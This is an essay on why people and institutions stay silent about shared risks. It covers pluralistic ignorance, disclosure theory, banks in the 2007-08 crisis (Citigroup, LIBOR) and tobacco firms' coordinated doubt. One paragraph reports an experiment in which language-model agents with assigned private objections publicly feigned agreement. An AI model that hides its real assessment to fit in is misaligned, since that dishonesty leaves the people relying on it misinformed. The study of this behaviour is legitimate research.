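One good reason to think these gaps overstate the problem is that the "actual" figures come from what people tell pollsters, and some may exaggerate their concern. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* tests for this with list experiments in Germany and the United States, in which people say only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. If polls do miss some sceptics, the public's guesses are more accurate than they look.

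The other reason is that people are bad at estimating percentages of any kind. *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports on surveys of more than 5,000 Germans and Americans by Kevin Tiede and colleagues. Participants tended to guess too low when the true share was large and too high when it was small. In one survey, 37 percent said they would donate 1 percent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and the average guess was 34 percent. Only 4 percent actually donated when they got the chance, but the average guess was 23 percent.

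This explains some of the gap. But a pull towards the middle alone should leave guesses about a large majority at around half or above. The Americans' average guesses in the table were all below 45 percent, so on average they mistook a majority for a minority.

### What happens when people learn the truth

If doubters keep quiet only because they think they are alone, telling them how many others agree should make them more willing to act. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically had the final say on whether their wives worked. Most of the young married men in their study privately supported women working outside the home, but they substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed. When the researchers corrected this belief, the men became more willing to help their wives look for jobs. Months later, their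 wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for work outside the home.

Climate experiments have been much less encouraging. Geiger and colleagues told half of their participants the true share of people in their country who believed in human-caused climate change. Among participants who believed in it themselves, this had at most a tiny effect on how willing they were to give strangers their opinion (0.05 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range that included zero). It didn't change their support for government action or their willingness to change their own lifestyles. A follow-up in Brazil suggests that people did absorb the information, since those who saw it estimated the share to be 10.8 points higher than those who didn't.

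Barnfield, Szewach and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Germany around the 2021 election, reported in *Information on public opinion has lasting effects on second-order climate beliefs*. They surveyed 2,801 people, 2,019 of whom answered again about two weeks later. Half saw real poll results, such as that 84 percent of people thought the government was not doing enough to protect the climate. In the second survey, this group still had higher estimates of public support, especially those whose estimates had been low at the start. The effects on their own attitudes and plans were small and short-lived, and mostly too weak to distinguish from chance.

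Tiede's team got much the same result with money. People who learned that 68 percent of others were willing to donate became more willing themselves, but this had no obvious effect on actual donations.

In the worldwide survey, each extra point in a person's estimate of other people's willingness went with a 0.46-point rise in their own chance of being willing. The experiments suggest that most of this link has some cause other than the estimate. Willing people may simply assume that others are willing too. If the estimate did cause the whole link, closing the 26-point gap would make roughly another 12 percent of the world's population willing.

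Correcting a misperception helps when the misperception is the main obstacle, which is probably why correction worked in Riyadh and mostly failed in Germany. A Saudi man who worried about what other men would think could stop worrying once he knew, but a German who learns that the public supports climate action still has to pay for the new heating system.

Speaking up is probably closer to the Saudi case, because fear of disapproval often prevents it. In an experiment cited by Barnfield and colleagues, Geiger and Swim led American psychology students to believe that their peers shared their views on climate change, and the students became more willing to discuss it. But Geiger and Swim could choose what to tell the students. When Geiger and colleagues used real polling figures in 11 countries, they found almost no effect.

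### How one person can decide whether everyone speaks

Knowing people's opinions is not enough to predict who will speak. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

Suppose ten people all privately think that their industry is heading for trouble. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must speak before they will. The thresholds run from 0 to 9, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 speaks, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken.

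If her threshold rises from 0 to 1, everybody waits for somebody else and nobody speaks. The average threshold has risen from 4.5 to 4.6, and the ten private opinions are unchanged.

The general rule is that in each round, everyone speaks whose threshold is no higher than the number who have spoken so far. The process stops when a round adds nobody new. Small changes elsewhere in the group can stop it partway:

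| Thresholds of the ten people | How many speak |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 5 |

An anonymous poll would find ten worried people in each of these groups. An observer who saw only public statements would think the first group was in uproar and the second had no concerns.

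The group's silence is also easily broken. If one outsider speaks, perhaps a journalist or a former employee, the two people with thresholds of 1 will join in, and everybody else will follow. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain how regimes that look secure can collapse suddenly once people discover how many others privately oppose them.

Some people have a high threshold for speaking up because they would lose their jobs if they did it alone. They need enough others to speak with them that firing them becomes impractical, and an anonymous poll doesn't provide that. A promise to speak once a certain number of others have made the same promise might help, because they would never be exposed on their own.

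Groups of language models can also look like silent doubters. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, YS (2026) ran group discussions among 20 AI agents, using 100 scenarios with each of eight models. YS gave 16 of the agents a private objection to the policy under discussion and told them to try to fit in. Depending on the model, between 64 and 94 percent of these dissenters were neutral or supportive in public. When YS removed the instruction to fit in, along with a statement that the others seemed to agree, the range was still 52 to 92 percent. One agent then objected openly and asked if it was the only one. With seven of the models, this led to a large rise in open opposition in at most 26 percent of scenarios, and with one of those seven it never did. Because YS assigned the agents' beliefs and counted neutral remarks as conformity, the experiment is better evidence of how models play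 a part than of why people keep quiet.

### From people to institutions

An institution doesn't have private doubts as a student does, but small groups of people decide what it will disclose, and the findings about boards apply directly to those groups. A bank's directors could each privately think its mortgage holdings were dangerous and still approve a reassuring statement because nobody else at the table seemed worried.

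It is harder to say whether firms misread each other in this way. They might, because they see their rivals mainly through public statements, which professionals write to sound confident. In research on prisons, guards and inmates each thought their own group was more hostile to the other than it was, partly because the group's most hard-line members had made themselves its spokesmen. A trade association that takes its line from its most stubborn members could give the other members the same false impression. Professionals can make this error too. Sparkman and colleagues cite a study in which many US congressional staff, whose job depends on knowing what voters want, underestimated support in their own districts for limits on carbon pollution.

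Firms, however, have much better ways of finding out what others think than a student at a party does. Dealers on Wall Street surveyed one another's prices, and by 2005 Andrew Forster at AIG knew that everyone he talked to was worried. If regular contact reduces pluralistic ignorance, as it seems to among directors and analysts, closely interlocked institutions should suffer from it less than strangers do. But a loan or a supply contract isn't a friendship, and people may be especially guarded with a firm that could call in their debts.

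Banks also have money at stake. A student who learns that her friends dislike heavy drinking can stop pretending to like it, but a bank that learns its rivals share its doubts about subprime bonds still owns the bonds and now knows that the likely buyers don't want them. It may well be more eager to sell but no more willing to talk. For these reasons, pluralistic ignorance probably explains more of the silence inside institutions than of the silence between them.

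A private survey like those that reveal pluralistic ignorance among colleagues could test whether it also occurs across competing firms, such as banks or AI companies. If senior people guessed their rivals' worries accurately but had all still kept quiet, the more likely explanation would be that nobody wanted to face the consequences of speaking up first.

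## Why no bank wanted to disclose a common risk first

Bankers can keep quiet about a risk even when they know their rivals share their worries, because investors may punish the first bank to speak. In the simplest economic theory, this silence shouldn't last long.

### Why silence should unravel

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981. Suppose every bank knows what its assets are worth, anywhere from 0 to 100 with each value equally likely, and can prove it at no cost. If no bank publishes its figure, investors value every bank at the average, 50. Banks worth more than 50 are then undervalued, so they publish. Investors now know that the silent banks are worth less than 50 and value them at 25. Banks worth between 25 and 50 then publish too, and the process continues until only the worst bank has nothing to gain by publishing, so investors can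 infer that a silent bank has the worst assets.

The argument needs strong assumptions. Alvarez and Barlevy (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Financial Contagion*, list five from an earlier survey. Disclosure must cost nothing, firms must be able to prove what they disclose, and investors must know that the firm has something to report and all interpret it the same way. Firms also can't have committed to a disclosure policy before seeing their own figures. Banks in 2007 didn't meet all of these conditions. For example, nobody could easily prove what a super-senior CDO tranche was worth, because these tranches hardly ever traded.

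Ronald Dye, an accounting researcher, studied what happens when investors can't tell whether a firm has anything to report. Suppose only half of the same banks have worked out what their assets are worth. Banks that know they are worth more than about 41 still publish. Those that know they are worth less stay silent, and investors value every silent bank at about 41 because they can't tell which ones are hiding a low value and which don't know their value yet. Even if 90 percent of the banks know their own value, the ones worth less than about 24 can hide.

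In 2007, banks could plausibly cite uncertainty as an excuse for not disclosing their losses. That August, the methods Citigroup was considering for valuing its super-senior tranches produced losses ranging from about $15 million to over $2 billion, according to the complaint the SEC (2010) later filed against it. Uncertainty is a much worse excuse for not disclosing how many of these assets a bank owned, and Citigroup had counted its own in April.

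Investors' uncertainty about what a firm knows also affects when the firm discloses. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, model a firm that can disclose before or after public news, such as a fall in a market index. Because a firm can't take back a disclosure, a manager who cares about the share price has a reason to wait. Suppose a bank knows it has lost 30, while investors who hear nothing assume 20. If the index then collapses and investors raise their guess to 45, the bank can publish its 30 and look better than they assumed. If the index recovers, it can keep quiet. Even a bank that has lost only 18 may wait, because good public news might raise its share price by more than its own announcement would.

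In a summary of this work, Acharya describes a possible "information blackout" before the public news, when firms disclose nothing voluntarily. Bad public news can then trigger a cluster of announcements, while good news slows them down.

### When one bank's health depends on others

In these arguments, each firm considers only how investors will interpret its own figures. Among interlocked banks, one bank's disclosure also affects other people's gains or losses, which economists call an externality. In Alvarez and Barlevy's model, each bank knows whether its own investments went bad but not whether other banks' did. A sound bank can still fail if a bad bank can't repay it, or if bad banks' hurried sales push down the price of assets it holds.

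One of their examples has three banks. Each has a 90 percent chance of being sound, but a sound bank still fails if either of the others is bad. For every 1 that investors put in, a bank can produce 1.22, while investors can get 1 elsewhere. If only one bank proves it is sound, the chance that the other two are sound is 81 percent. Investors can then expect at most 0.81 × 1.22 = 0.99, so they refuse to lend, and the bank gains nothing by disclosing.

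If all three banks disclosed, there would be a 73 percent chance that they were all sound, in which case each could earn a surplus of 0.22. The expected surplus for the three together is 0.48, so it is worthwhile for all of them to disclose if it costs each bank no more than 0.16. Yet at a cost of 0.16, no bank would choose to disclose, whatever it expected the others to do, because each ignores how much its own figures would help investors judge the other two. A law could make them all disclose, but every bank would have a reason to back out of a voluntary agreement.

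### Ten banks and a hidden loss

Disclosure can also harm a bank's neighbours. In a simple example, ten banks each have capital of 50, which is the amount a bank can lose and still repay its debts. Eight are hiding losses of 10 each, and two are insolvent because they are hiding losses of 60 each. Funders know that two banks are weak but not which two. They expect any given bank to have the average loss of 20, which would leave it with capital of 30, so they keep lending to all ten.

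A sound bank that published its loss of 10 would gain 2 in cheaper funding. But if the two weak banks failed, they would have to dump their assets, and the fall in prices would cost every sound bank 10. If a sound bank thinks its disclosure has more than a 20 percent chance of exposing the weak banks, it expects to lose more than the 2 it would gain, so it stays silent.

Its disclosure might expose them because each one makes the remaining silent banks look worse:

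| Sound banks that have disclosed | Average loss at the silent banks | Chance that a silent bank is weak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20% |
| 1 | 21 | 22% |
| 3 | 24 | 29% |
| 6 | 35 | 50% |
| 8 | 60 | 100% |

Suppose funders refuse to lend once the chance that a silent bank is weak passes one in four. After the third disclosure, they cut off all seven silent banks, although five of them are sound. Those five will rush to publish their figures, which exposes the two weak banks. The first bank to disclose therefore has to guess whether two more will follow. If a sound bank is certain that the others will disclose, it can't prevent the failures and may as well disclose too and collect its 2. So both general silence and general openness can last, much as denial and realism can in Bénabou's model.

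The 20 percent rule leaves out what happens later. With nobody checking on them, the two weak banks may keep buying mortgage securities. Suppose they are certain to fail in a year, and each sound bank will then lose 25. Silence would cost the eight sound banks a total of 200. Disclosing the risk now would cost them 64, after subtracting 16 in cheaper funding from 80 in losses. A manager who foresaw this would disclose the risk at once, but one whose pay depends on this year's share price might not, and an optimistic one might expect the weak banks to survive.

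Even patient managers with accurate beliefs can wait too long. Suppose the two weak banks have a 30 percent chance of failing next year and will otherwise just manage to repay their debts. Waiting costs each sound bank 7.5 on average, compared with 8 for disclosing now, so they all prefer to wait. But the weak banks also owe money to lenders outside the group. Those lenders would lose 20 if the two banks failed now and, say, 200 if they failed after the losses had grown for another year, so waiting costs them 60 on average. In total, waiting costs 120 and disclosing now costs 84, though waiting would cost less if the chance of failure were below 21 percent. The sound banks have no reason to count the outside lenders' losses, so they keep quiet although disclosure would be better overall.

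### When the banks finally spoke

Real banks were also slow to disclose risks. Bischof, Laux and Leuz's *Accounting for Financial Stability* (2020; *Journal of Financial Economics*, 2021) compared what 20 prominent banks disclosed between late 2006 and late 2008 with the timeline of the crisis. Ten were American and together held 71 percent of the assets of all listed US banks. The other ten were European and included some smaller banks that failed early. Twelve of the 20 went through a bailout, takeover, run or bankruptcy.

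Only JP Morgan and BNP Paribas gave basic information about subprime mortgages in their 2006 annual reports. By the researchers' count, none of the other 18 banks disclosed anything specific until September 2007, although Citigroup had given its misleading $13 billion figure on a call with investors in July. By then the trouble was already public. The subprime lender New Century had announced refinancing problems, the rating agencies had downgraded hundreds of securities, and BNP Paribas had closed three funds because it could no longer value their assets.

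In August the SEC asked Lehman Brothers about its exposure to subprime mortgages. Lehman thought the chance of a material loss was remote, and the SEC closed the matter on 19 September without further questions.

Merrill Lynch and Washington Mutual were the first big US banks to publish bad news about subprime, on 5 October. Citigroup, Bank of America, Bear Stearns and Lehman gave details in the first half of November. This looks like the clustering that Acharya and colleagues predicted. But disclosure models usually assume that a firm that discloses tells the whole truth, and these banks kept revising their figures. Merrill raised its write-downs from $4.5 billion to $7.9 billion within three weeks. It also reported a net subprime exposure of $5.7 billion, then three months later published a figure of $46 billion before hedges, because it had become less sure that the hedges would pay.

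In August 2007, banks in Europe put out statements with reassuring phrases such as "well protected" and "limited exposure", but gave no amounts. IKB, a German bank, had made subprime commitments through a separate company called Rhineland Funding. On 20 July, IKB called its subprime exposure "insignificant". It issued a profit warning on 30 July and needed a bailout on 1 August. Deutsche Bank and other lenders had cut its credit lines before the warning, so IKB's statements were no longer reassuring the lenders it most needed to convince.

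To see whether disclosure frightened investors, Bischof and colleagues looked at the share prices of the ten US banks and the price of insuring their debt with credit default swaps. On average, both barely moved when a bank disclosed its subprime exposure. They moved much more in response to other events, such as Bernanke's warning on 20 July 2007 that subprime losses could reach $100 billion. The ten banks' swap prices also moved largely together. When Merrill announced on 30 October that its chief executive was leaving, the cost of insuring all ten banks' debt jumped, which suggests that investors saw the hazard as shared.

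Investors reacted badly to each bank's first quarterly or annual report that covered subprime. The researchers suggest this was because the reports often revised earlier figures upward, and investors may also have been losing confidence in what the banks told them.

### Losses on ordinary loans

Banks were also slow to admit losses on their ordinary loans, which make up most of their assets. Bischof and colleagues compared what 237 listed US banks had set aside for bad loans at the end of 2008 with loss forecasts that regulators and analysts made between February and May 2009. For the 15 large banks with the best data, the typical forecast was about three times what the bank had set aside. For all 237 banks it was about five times, though this figure is rougher because the researchers had to assume that every bank would lose the same share of each type of loan.

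The forecasts were close to the 15 large banks' actual losses over the next three years, though the typical forecast was about 9 percent too high.

Accounting rules may have contributed to the banks' silence, but they didn't require it. At the time, banks could record only losses that had probably already happened, not those they expected in the future. They could still tell investors about expected losses elsewhere. Bischof and colleagues found that only 23 of 911 financial institutions used their SEC filings in 2007 and 2008 to warn of loan losses that they had not yet recorded. None did so in the second half of 2008, when a severe recession was already under way.

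Banks also had to estimate the market value of their loans in the notes to their accounts, where they could reveal losses without reducing their reported capital, and some did. Capital One had set aside $4.5 billion, but its notes implied losses of $14.6 billion, which was more than the forecasts. The rules may have kept Capital One from setting aside more. But for the typical large bank, the forecast was about a third higher than the losses implied by the notes and the accounts together.

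The other explanation is that banks had reasons to hide the losses. Setting money aside for losses reduces the capital a bank can count towards the regulatory minimum, so banks near that minimum have the strongest reason to avoid doing so. Bischof and colleagues found that the banks with the lowest capital set aside less than others with similar loans. They found no such link in the notes, where admitting a loss didn't affect capital. Sincere optimism among managers should have lowered both figures, so this suggests that banks understated losses deliberately, although the figures in the notes were less reliable and may have been too noisy to show a link.

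Better evidence comes from a check the European Central Bank ran before it took over supervision of the largest European banks in 2014. Examiners reassessed the loans at 130 banks under the accounting rules then in force and raised the provisions for losses at 112 of them. The increases tended to be larger at banks with little capital, and smaller at those that had already cut dividends or raised new money. The accounts were from 2013, well after the crisis, but the increases show that the rules had left banks room to report larger losses.

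Banks were honestly unsure about some things, such as whether their hedges would pay. Bischof and colleagues think this uncertainty can explain some of the later revisions, but not why banks didn't publish simple lists of their holdings. They don't accuse the banks of breaking accounting rules, because outsiders can't know what losses managers expected.

### Citigroup's $13 billion

Citigroup left assets out of its $13 billion figure and also told investors four times that the figure was down from $24 billion at the end of 2006. Part of this reduction wasn't real. According to the SEC complaint, Citigroup had packed unsold lower tranches and other subprime assets into new CDOs and kept the super-senior tranches, which it didn't count.

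In April 2007 an internal document put the omitted tranches and guarantees at $37.8 billion and described their risk of default as "extremely small". By mid-September the omission was harder to defend. Citigroup had bought about $25 billion of the CDOs' short-term debt because it expected its guarantees would soon force it to, and senior managers were preparing to record losses on the tranches.

Later that month, staff drafted a script for an announcement on 1 October. They mentioned in the draft that even the highest-rated tranches had begun to lose value. An investment bank officer pointed out that listeners might think $13 billion was the whole exposure. An investor relations employee replied that there was no choice, because Citigroup had never discussed these tranches before and the investment bank seemed not to want them mentioned. The officer then suggested removing the passage to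 avoid questions about the tranches. In the final script, staff wrote that Citigroup had kept most of its highest-rated tranches, but not how many.

An internal Citigroup presentation on 4 October put the bank's total exposure at $55.7 billion. On 15 October Citigroup again told investors that its exposure was slightly below $13 billion. It published the full amount on 4 November, after further downgrades, and warned of $8 billion to $11 billion in new losses.

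Citigroup's earlier statements had made it harder to be honest. If it had disclosed in October the tranches it had left out, investors would have asked why it had not done so in July. The complaint contains no evidence that Citigroup was trying to protect other banks, so this case supports only the simplest part of the theory, that a firm keeps quiet to protect its own share price. The SEC also did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive investors, because negligence was enough for the main charge. Citigroup's former finance chief paid $100,000 and its former head of investor relations paid $80,000, and both settled without admitting the SEC's findings.

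### Barclays and the cost of borrowing

The London Interbank Offered Rate (LIBOR) was a benchmark used to set payments on loans and financial contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. Every day, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate at which it could borrow from other banks. The dollar panel had 16 banks, and the dollar rate was the average of the middle eight estimates. Anyone with access to the data could also see each bank's estimate, so a bank that submitted a high rate was telling the market that other banks thought it was risky.

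Barclays submitted some of the highest rates when the crisis began. On 3 September 2007 Bloomberg published an article asking why other banks were charging it so much to borrow. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) on Barclays from the FSA, then Britain's financial regulator, senior managers were worried about the publicity, and less senior managers told the staff who made the submissions to lower them. One manager instructed that Barclays should not "stick its head above the parapet".

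On 29 November 2007, a Barclays employee planned to submit a rate of 5.50 percent for one-month dollar loans, although the offers Barclays saw in the market were at 5.60. On a conference call, colleagues overruled him because 5.50 would have been 0.20 percentage points above the next highest bank. Barclays submitted 5.30. After JP Morgan agreed to take over Bear Stearns in March 2008, a manager told the submitters to match the rest of the market. In one working day, Barclays cut its 12-month rate by 0.46 percentage points, moving from the highest rate on the panel to below seven other banks.

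Staff at Barclays believed that other banks were hiding the same problem. In August 2007 one wrote, "Draw your own conclusions about why people are going for unrealistically low libors." The CFTC (2012), the US regulator of futures and swaps, quotes another who objected in October 2008 that he would not be "posting honest prices", but followed the instruction anyway. Pluralistic ignorance therefore can't explain the low rates. Staff kept them down because they had seen what happened to the bank that stood out.

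Barclays also could not have corrected the benchmark alone. Between September 2007 and December 2008, its three-month dollar estimate was among the four highest, or tied with one of them, 89 percent of the time. Because the calculation dropped the top four, a higher and more honest figure would usually have made little difference to the published rate and would mostly have brought Barclays more bad press.

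Barclays told regulators some of this. In April 2008 a manager told the FSA that the bank had put its head above the parapet, "got it shot off", and put it back down, so it was "clean in principle". But in March, when the FSA asked what Barclays was paying to borrow for a year, the bank said it was paying exactly LIBOR, although the employee responsible had intended to say 20 basis points more. Barclays later gave Parliament's Treasury Committee a list of 13 communications that raised the question of whether the authorities should have noticed. The FSA then published an internal audit of what its staff had known.

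UBS also had directives mainly meant to avoid bad publicity about its submissions and creditworthiness, according to the regulator's notice *UBS fined £160 million for significant failings in relation to LIBOR*. Both banks also committed the separate offence of manipulating rates to profit from their own trades. Barclays paid £59.5 million to the FSA, $200 million to the CFTC and $160 million to the US Justice Department for both kinds of misconduct combined.

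LIBOR submissions are the best evidence that banks feared disclosing first, because Barclays had already suffered for submitting higher rates than its rivals. They are weaker evidence of how much the other banks were hiding, because the submissions were estimates, lending between banks had almost stopped, and some banks may have been able to borrow more cheaply than Barclays.

### The case for keeping quiet

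Some silence may be in the public interest. Banks often borrow for days or weeks and hold assets that they can't sell quickly without a loss. For example, a bank might owe lenders 90 tomorrow and hold assets that will pay 100 if it keeps them but would fetch only 80 in a hurried sale. The bank is solvent if its lenders stay, but if enough of them leave, it must sell at a loss and can't repay everyone. Each lender who expects the others to leave is therefore right to leave too. News of even a modest loss could start such a run, and regulators who fear one may prefer not to press banks for details.

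Alvarez and Barlevy give another argument for secrecy. In their main model, every bank has a worthwhile project that needs funding. If investors are willing to fund all the banks without information, forcing the banks to disclose their condition can only do harm, because the weak ones will lose their funding. It may even be best to forbid disclosure. Sound banks then pay a little more to borrow than they would if investors knew the truth, but the group as a whole has a kind of insurance against losing funding. Banks have long practiced this kind of secrecy. Before the Federal Reserve existed, American clearing houses, which were associations of banks, went to great lengths to limit what the public could learn about their members.

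This argument assumes that weak banks use the money well. In another version of the model, a bank with little to lose can divert new funds for its own benefit, and compulsory disclosure may then help even in normal times. The two weak banks in the ten-bank example fit this version because they use their funding to add to their losses. In both versions, the case for compulsory disclosure depends on strong spillovers between banks. Alvarez and Barlevy argue that without these spillovers, a bank that chooses not to disclose is usually right that the cost exceeds the benefit.

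Bischof and colleagues reply that secrecy doesn't work once a crisis is under way, because investors react before banks disclose anything. Share prices had been falling since May 2007, and the cost of insuring banks' debt was often high before they disclosed their exposure. Investors knew that some banks held bad mortgages, and when banks stayed silent, investors suspected all of them. In Alvarez and Barlevy's model, too, compulsory disclosure can make society better off when funding has frozen and spillovers are severe, as long as it isn't too expensive. The 2009 stress tests, in which US regulators published estimates of individual banks' losses, were a real example.

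The small market reactions to disclosure also suggest that the fear of panic was exaggerated, but, as Bischof and colleagues acknowledge, investors had already guessed much of the bad news by the time the banks spoke. If Citigroup had announced $50 billion of subprime exposure in April 2007, the reaction might have been much worse. The announcement might also have stopped Citigroup and others from adding to their holdings that summer, and nobody can say which effect would have been larger.

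Even if secrecy is sometimes justified, false or misleading figures are hard to defend on the same grounds. A bank that does not publish its exposure leaves investors uncertain, but one that claims $13 billion when it has $55 billion gives them a reason to disbelieve every other bank's figure. Bischof and colleagues think this loss of trust probably did more damage than any overreaction to bad news, though they could not measure it directly. Some of the damage would have fallen on banks that had told the truth.

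## How tobacco companies kept each other and their dependents silent

American cigarette makers worked out together what to tell the public about smoking, and a federal judge spent years establishing what they had agreed and what they had known. Nobody has shown that the big banks made a similar agreement to hide their mortgage losses.

In 1999 the US government sued the largest manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler of the US District Court for the District of Columbia heard the case without a jury over nine months and ruled against the companies in August 2006. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2016), she wrote that her ruling had contained over 4,000 findings of fact and that the government had proved its case by "overwhelming evidence". The appeals court, the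 D.C. Circuit, upheld the manufacturers' liability in *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), and the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

### The Frank Statement and the joint bodies

In 1953 researchers reported that tar from cigarette smoke caused skin cancer in mice, and the press spread the news. That December the heads of the big cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to help them reply. Of the six largest companies, only Liggett stayed out. Decades later it became the first to admit the hazard, and Judge Kessler exempted it from the remedies she ordered, as CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported.

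The companies replied with an advertisement, the "Frank Statement", which ran in newspapers across the country on 4 January 1954. In it they said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and promised to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and reveal what it found. *The Defendants Caused the Charged Mailings and Wire Transmissions*, part of the government's later proposed findings, lists the advertisement as the first of 148 alleged acts of racketeering.

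To carry out the research, the companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, after the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer. In a press release that March, the companies announced that independent doctors and scientists would set the council's research policy. But the companies' own research directors had helped industry lawyers and Hill & Knowlton screen candidates for its first scientific advisory board, according to the Justice Department's *United States' Preliminary Proposed Findings of Fact*, which presents the government's case, not the court's conclusions.

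A second joint body, the Tobacco Institute, handled publicity and lobbying. In 1961 it told newspapers that recent research tended to weaken the claim that smoking was a major contributor to lung cancer, and in 1965 it called the matter an "open question". Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the institute, was more candid in a May 1972 memo to its president. He wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had relied on a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it", according to Kessler's finding on the memo, which SourceWatch's *The RICO Case against Tobacco* reproduces. He also listed encouraging objective research as part of the strategy, so he may not have thought it dishonest.

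### Who chose the research

The companies' lawyers had a large say in what the industry funded. The Council for Tobacco Research ran separate "special projects", which lawyers recommended and the companies approved. In 1974 Curtis Judge, the president of Lorillard, agreed to a larger budget for the council only if the industry reviewed its research as a whole. The companies set up a review committee of executives and company lawyers, chaired by an outside lawyer, David Hardy. Its successor, the Research Liaison Committee, met several times a year.

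The Justice Department's account of those meetings gives a good idea of what the committee wanted:

| Meeting | Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 1975 | Test whether genes separately cause both smoking and susceptibility to disease | Approved |
| July 1975 | Animal experiments for the same genetics project | Rejected, after a warning that critics could attack the emphasis on nicotine |
| December 1975 | Survey comparing annoyance about smoking with other daily irritations | Approved, for $45,000 from an account held by a law firm |
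| July 1976 | Duke University proposal concerning high lung cancer rates in tobacco-growing parts of North Carolina | Rejected |

The account gives no reason for the rejection of the Duke proposal, and funders turn down proposals for many reasons. But the approved projects could all have helped the industry in court or before a regulator. The members hoped the survey would show that only a vocal minority minded other people's smoke. In July 1976 they argued over a plan for a conference on nicotine and other drugs. Some wanted the companies' top lawyers to decide on it and keep no records.

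The companies' scientists were unhappy with the council too. In 1970 the research directors of all six companies complained that it concentrated on diseases associated with smoking and was too defensive, not that it was secretive. They wanted it to serve the industry better.

Kessler was especially harsh about the lawyers. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she accused them of often hiding the industry's ties to its paid witnesses, devising policies for destroying documents and making "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege". She called their conduct a "sad and disquieting chapter" in the history of the profession.

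### Why each company needed the others' silence

The tobacco companies all sold much the same product. A smoker with lung cancer who sued one of them had to show that cigarettes cause the disease, and the company could answer that scientists had not settled the question. If one manufacturer admitted that cigarettes cause lung cancer, plaintiffs could quote the admission against all the others.

Company lawyers recognized the risk of lawsuits early. Helmut Wakeham, who became Philip Morris's director of research in 1960, told the historian Richard Kluger that the company's house counsel, Paul Smith, "continuously raised the specter" of a lost lawsuit. Wakeham thought Smith saw the health question as his route to power within the company.

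In 1977 the companies extended the arrangement abroad. Philip Morris, Reynolds, British American Tobacco and several European manufacturers met under the code name Operation Berkshire and formed the International Committee on Smoking Issues. According to the Justice Department, the committee's first aim was a voluntary agreement that no member would make concessions beyond a certain point, so a government that wanted more would have to go to court.

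A bank that disclosed first in 2007 mostly drew suspicion to itself, but a cigarette company that admitted the hazard could also try to sell a safer cigarette. Suppose one of six equal, silent companies admits that ordinary cigarettes cause cancer, and the admission costs every company 20 in lawsuits. If the company has a safer product that rivals need years to copy, it also wins customers worth 30, taking 6 from each of the other five, for a net gain of 10. If rivals can copy the product quickly, the customers are worth only 10, and the company loses 10 overall.

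| | Company that admits | Each silent rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals need years to catch up | +10 | −26 |
| Rivals catch up quickly | −10 | −22 |

Silence was safe for the tobacco companies as long as none of them got far ahead of the others. A company could get ahead by studying in its own laboratories what smoke does to living tissue, so its competitors had good reason to want no one to do that research. Research also produced documents that plaintiffs could demand to see.

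In such a small industry, the companies may not have needed any explicit agreement. The government hired the economist and physician Jeffrey Harris, at $400 an hour, to testify on whether their conduct was best described as competition or collusion. He wrote in *Written Direct Testimony of Jeffrey E. Harris, M.D., Ph.D* that the four largest manufacturers had 87 percent of the American market in 1982. When Congress raised the cigarette tax by 8 cents a pack, the manufacturers raised their wholesale price by 16 cents. Harris had argued in the 1980s that the tax gave them a signal to raise prices together without discussing it. They could have kept quiet about health in the same way.

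### The gentleman's agreement on research

The most disputed of the alleged pacts is a "gentleman's agreement" that no company would study the biological effects of smoking in its own laboratories. The main evidence for it comes from people who worked in the industry.

In a 1968 memo to Clifford Goldsmith, Philip Morris's chief of operations, Wakeham wrote that he had reason to believe some of the major companies were doing more biological studies in their own facilities despite the agreement. He therefore wanted Philip Morris to do the same. SourceWatch's *Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development* quotes him on the "real need to obtain our own facts and data" to counteract conclusions from public health studies.

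This is strong evidence that some such understanding existed, because Wakeham was a senior insider writing privately to a colleague and didn't need to explain what the agreement was. It is equally strong evidence that the agreement was already breaking down. Wakeham wanted the research to use against outside scientists, and nothing in his argument suggests that he planned to tell smokers the results.

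William Farone, a chemist who later held a senior research post at Philip Morris, testified about the agreement in several trials. In a California smoker's lawsuit in 2002, he said that the companies had agreed not to study the effects of smoking in the United States, but that Philip Morris had secretly run such studies while hiring people to "question the studies of others" (California Healthline, *Philip Morris 'Secretly' Conducted Studies on Effects of Cigarette Smoking, Witness Testifies*). In the government's case, he testified that the industry had not made safer cigarettes because doing so would have meant admitting that smoking was unhealthy (California Healthline, *Former Philip Morris Employee Testifies in DOJ Case*).

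Philip Morris did some of its secret work at home, where Victor DeNoble and Paul Mele studied nicotine in rats at its Virginia laboratories. *Day 125 William Anthony Farone* (2013), a blog report of Farone's evidence in a later trial, describes under the heading "litigation chill" how the company cut back its scientific research in 1984, a few months after dismissing its president and executive vice president. Philip Morris's lawyers later wrote to Mele and DeNoble, accusing them of breaking their confidentiality agreements and threatening action over any further breach.

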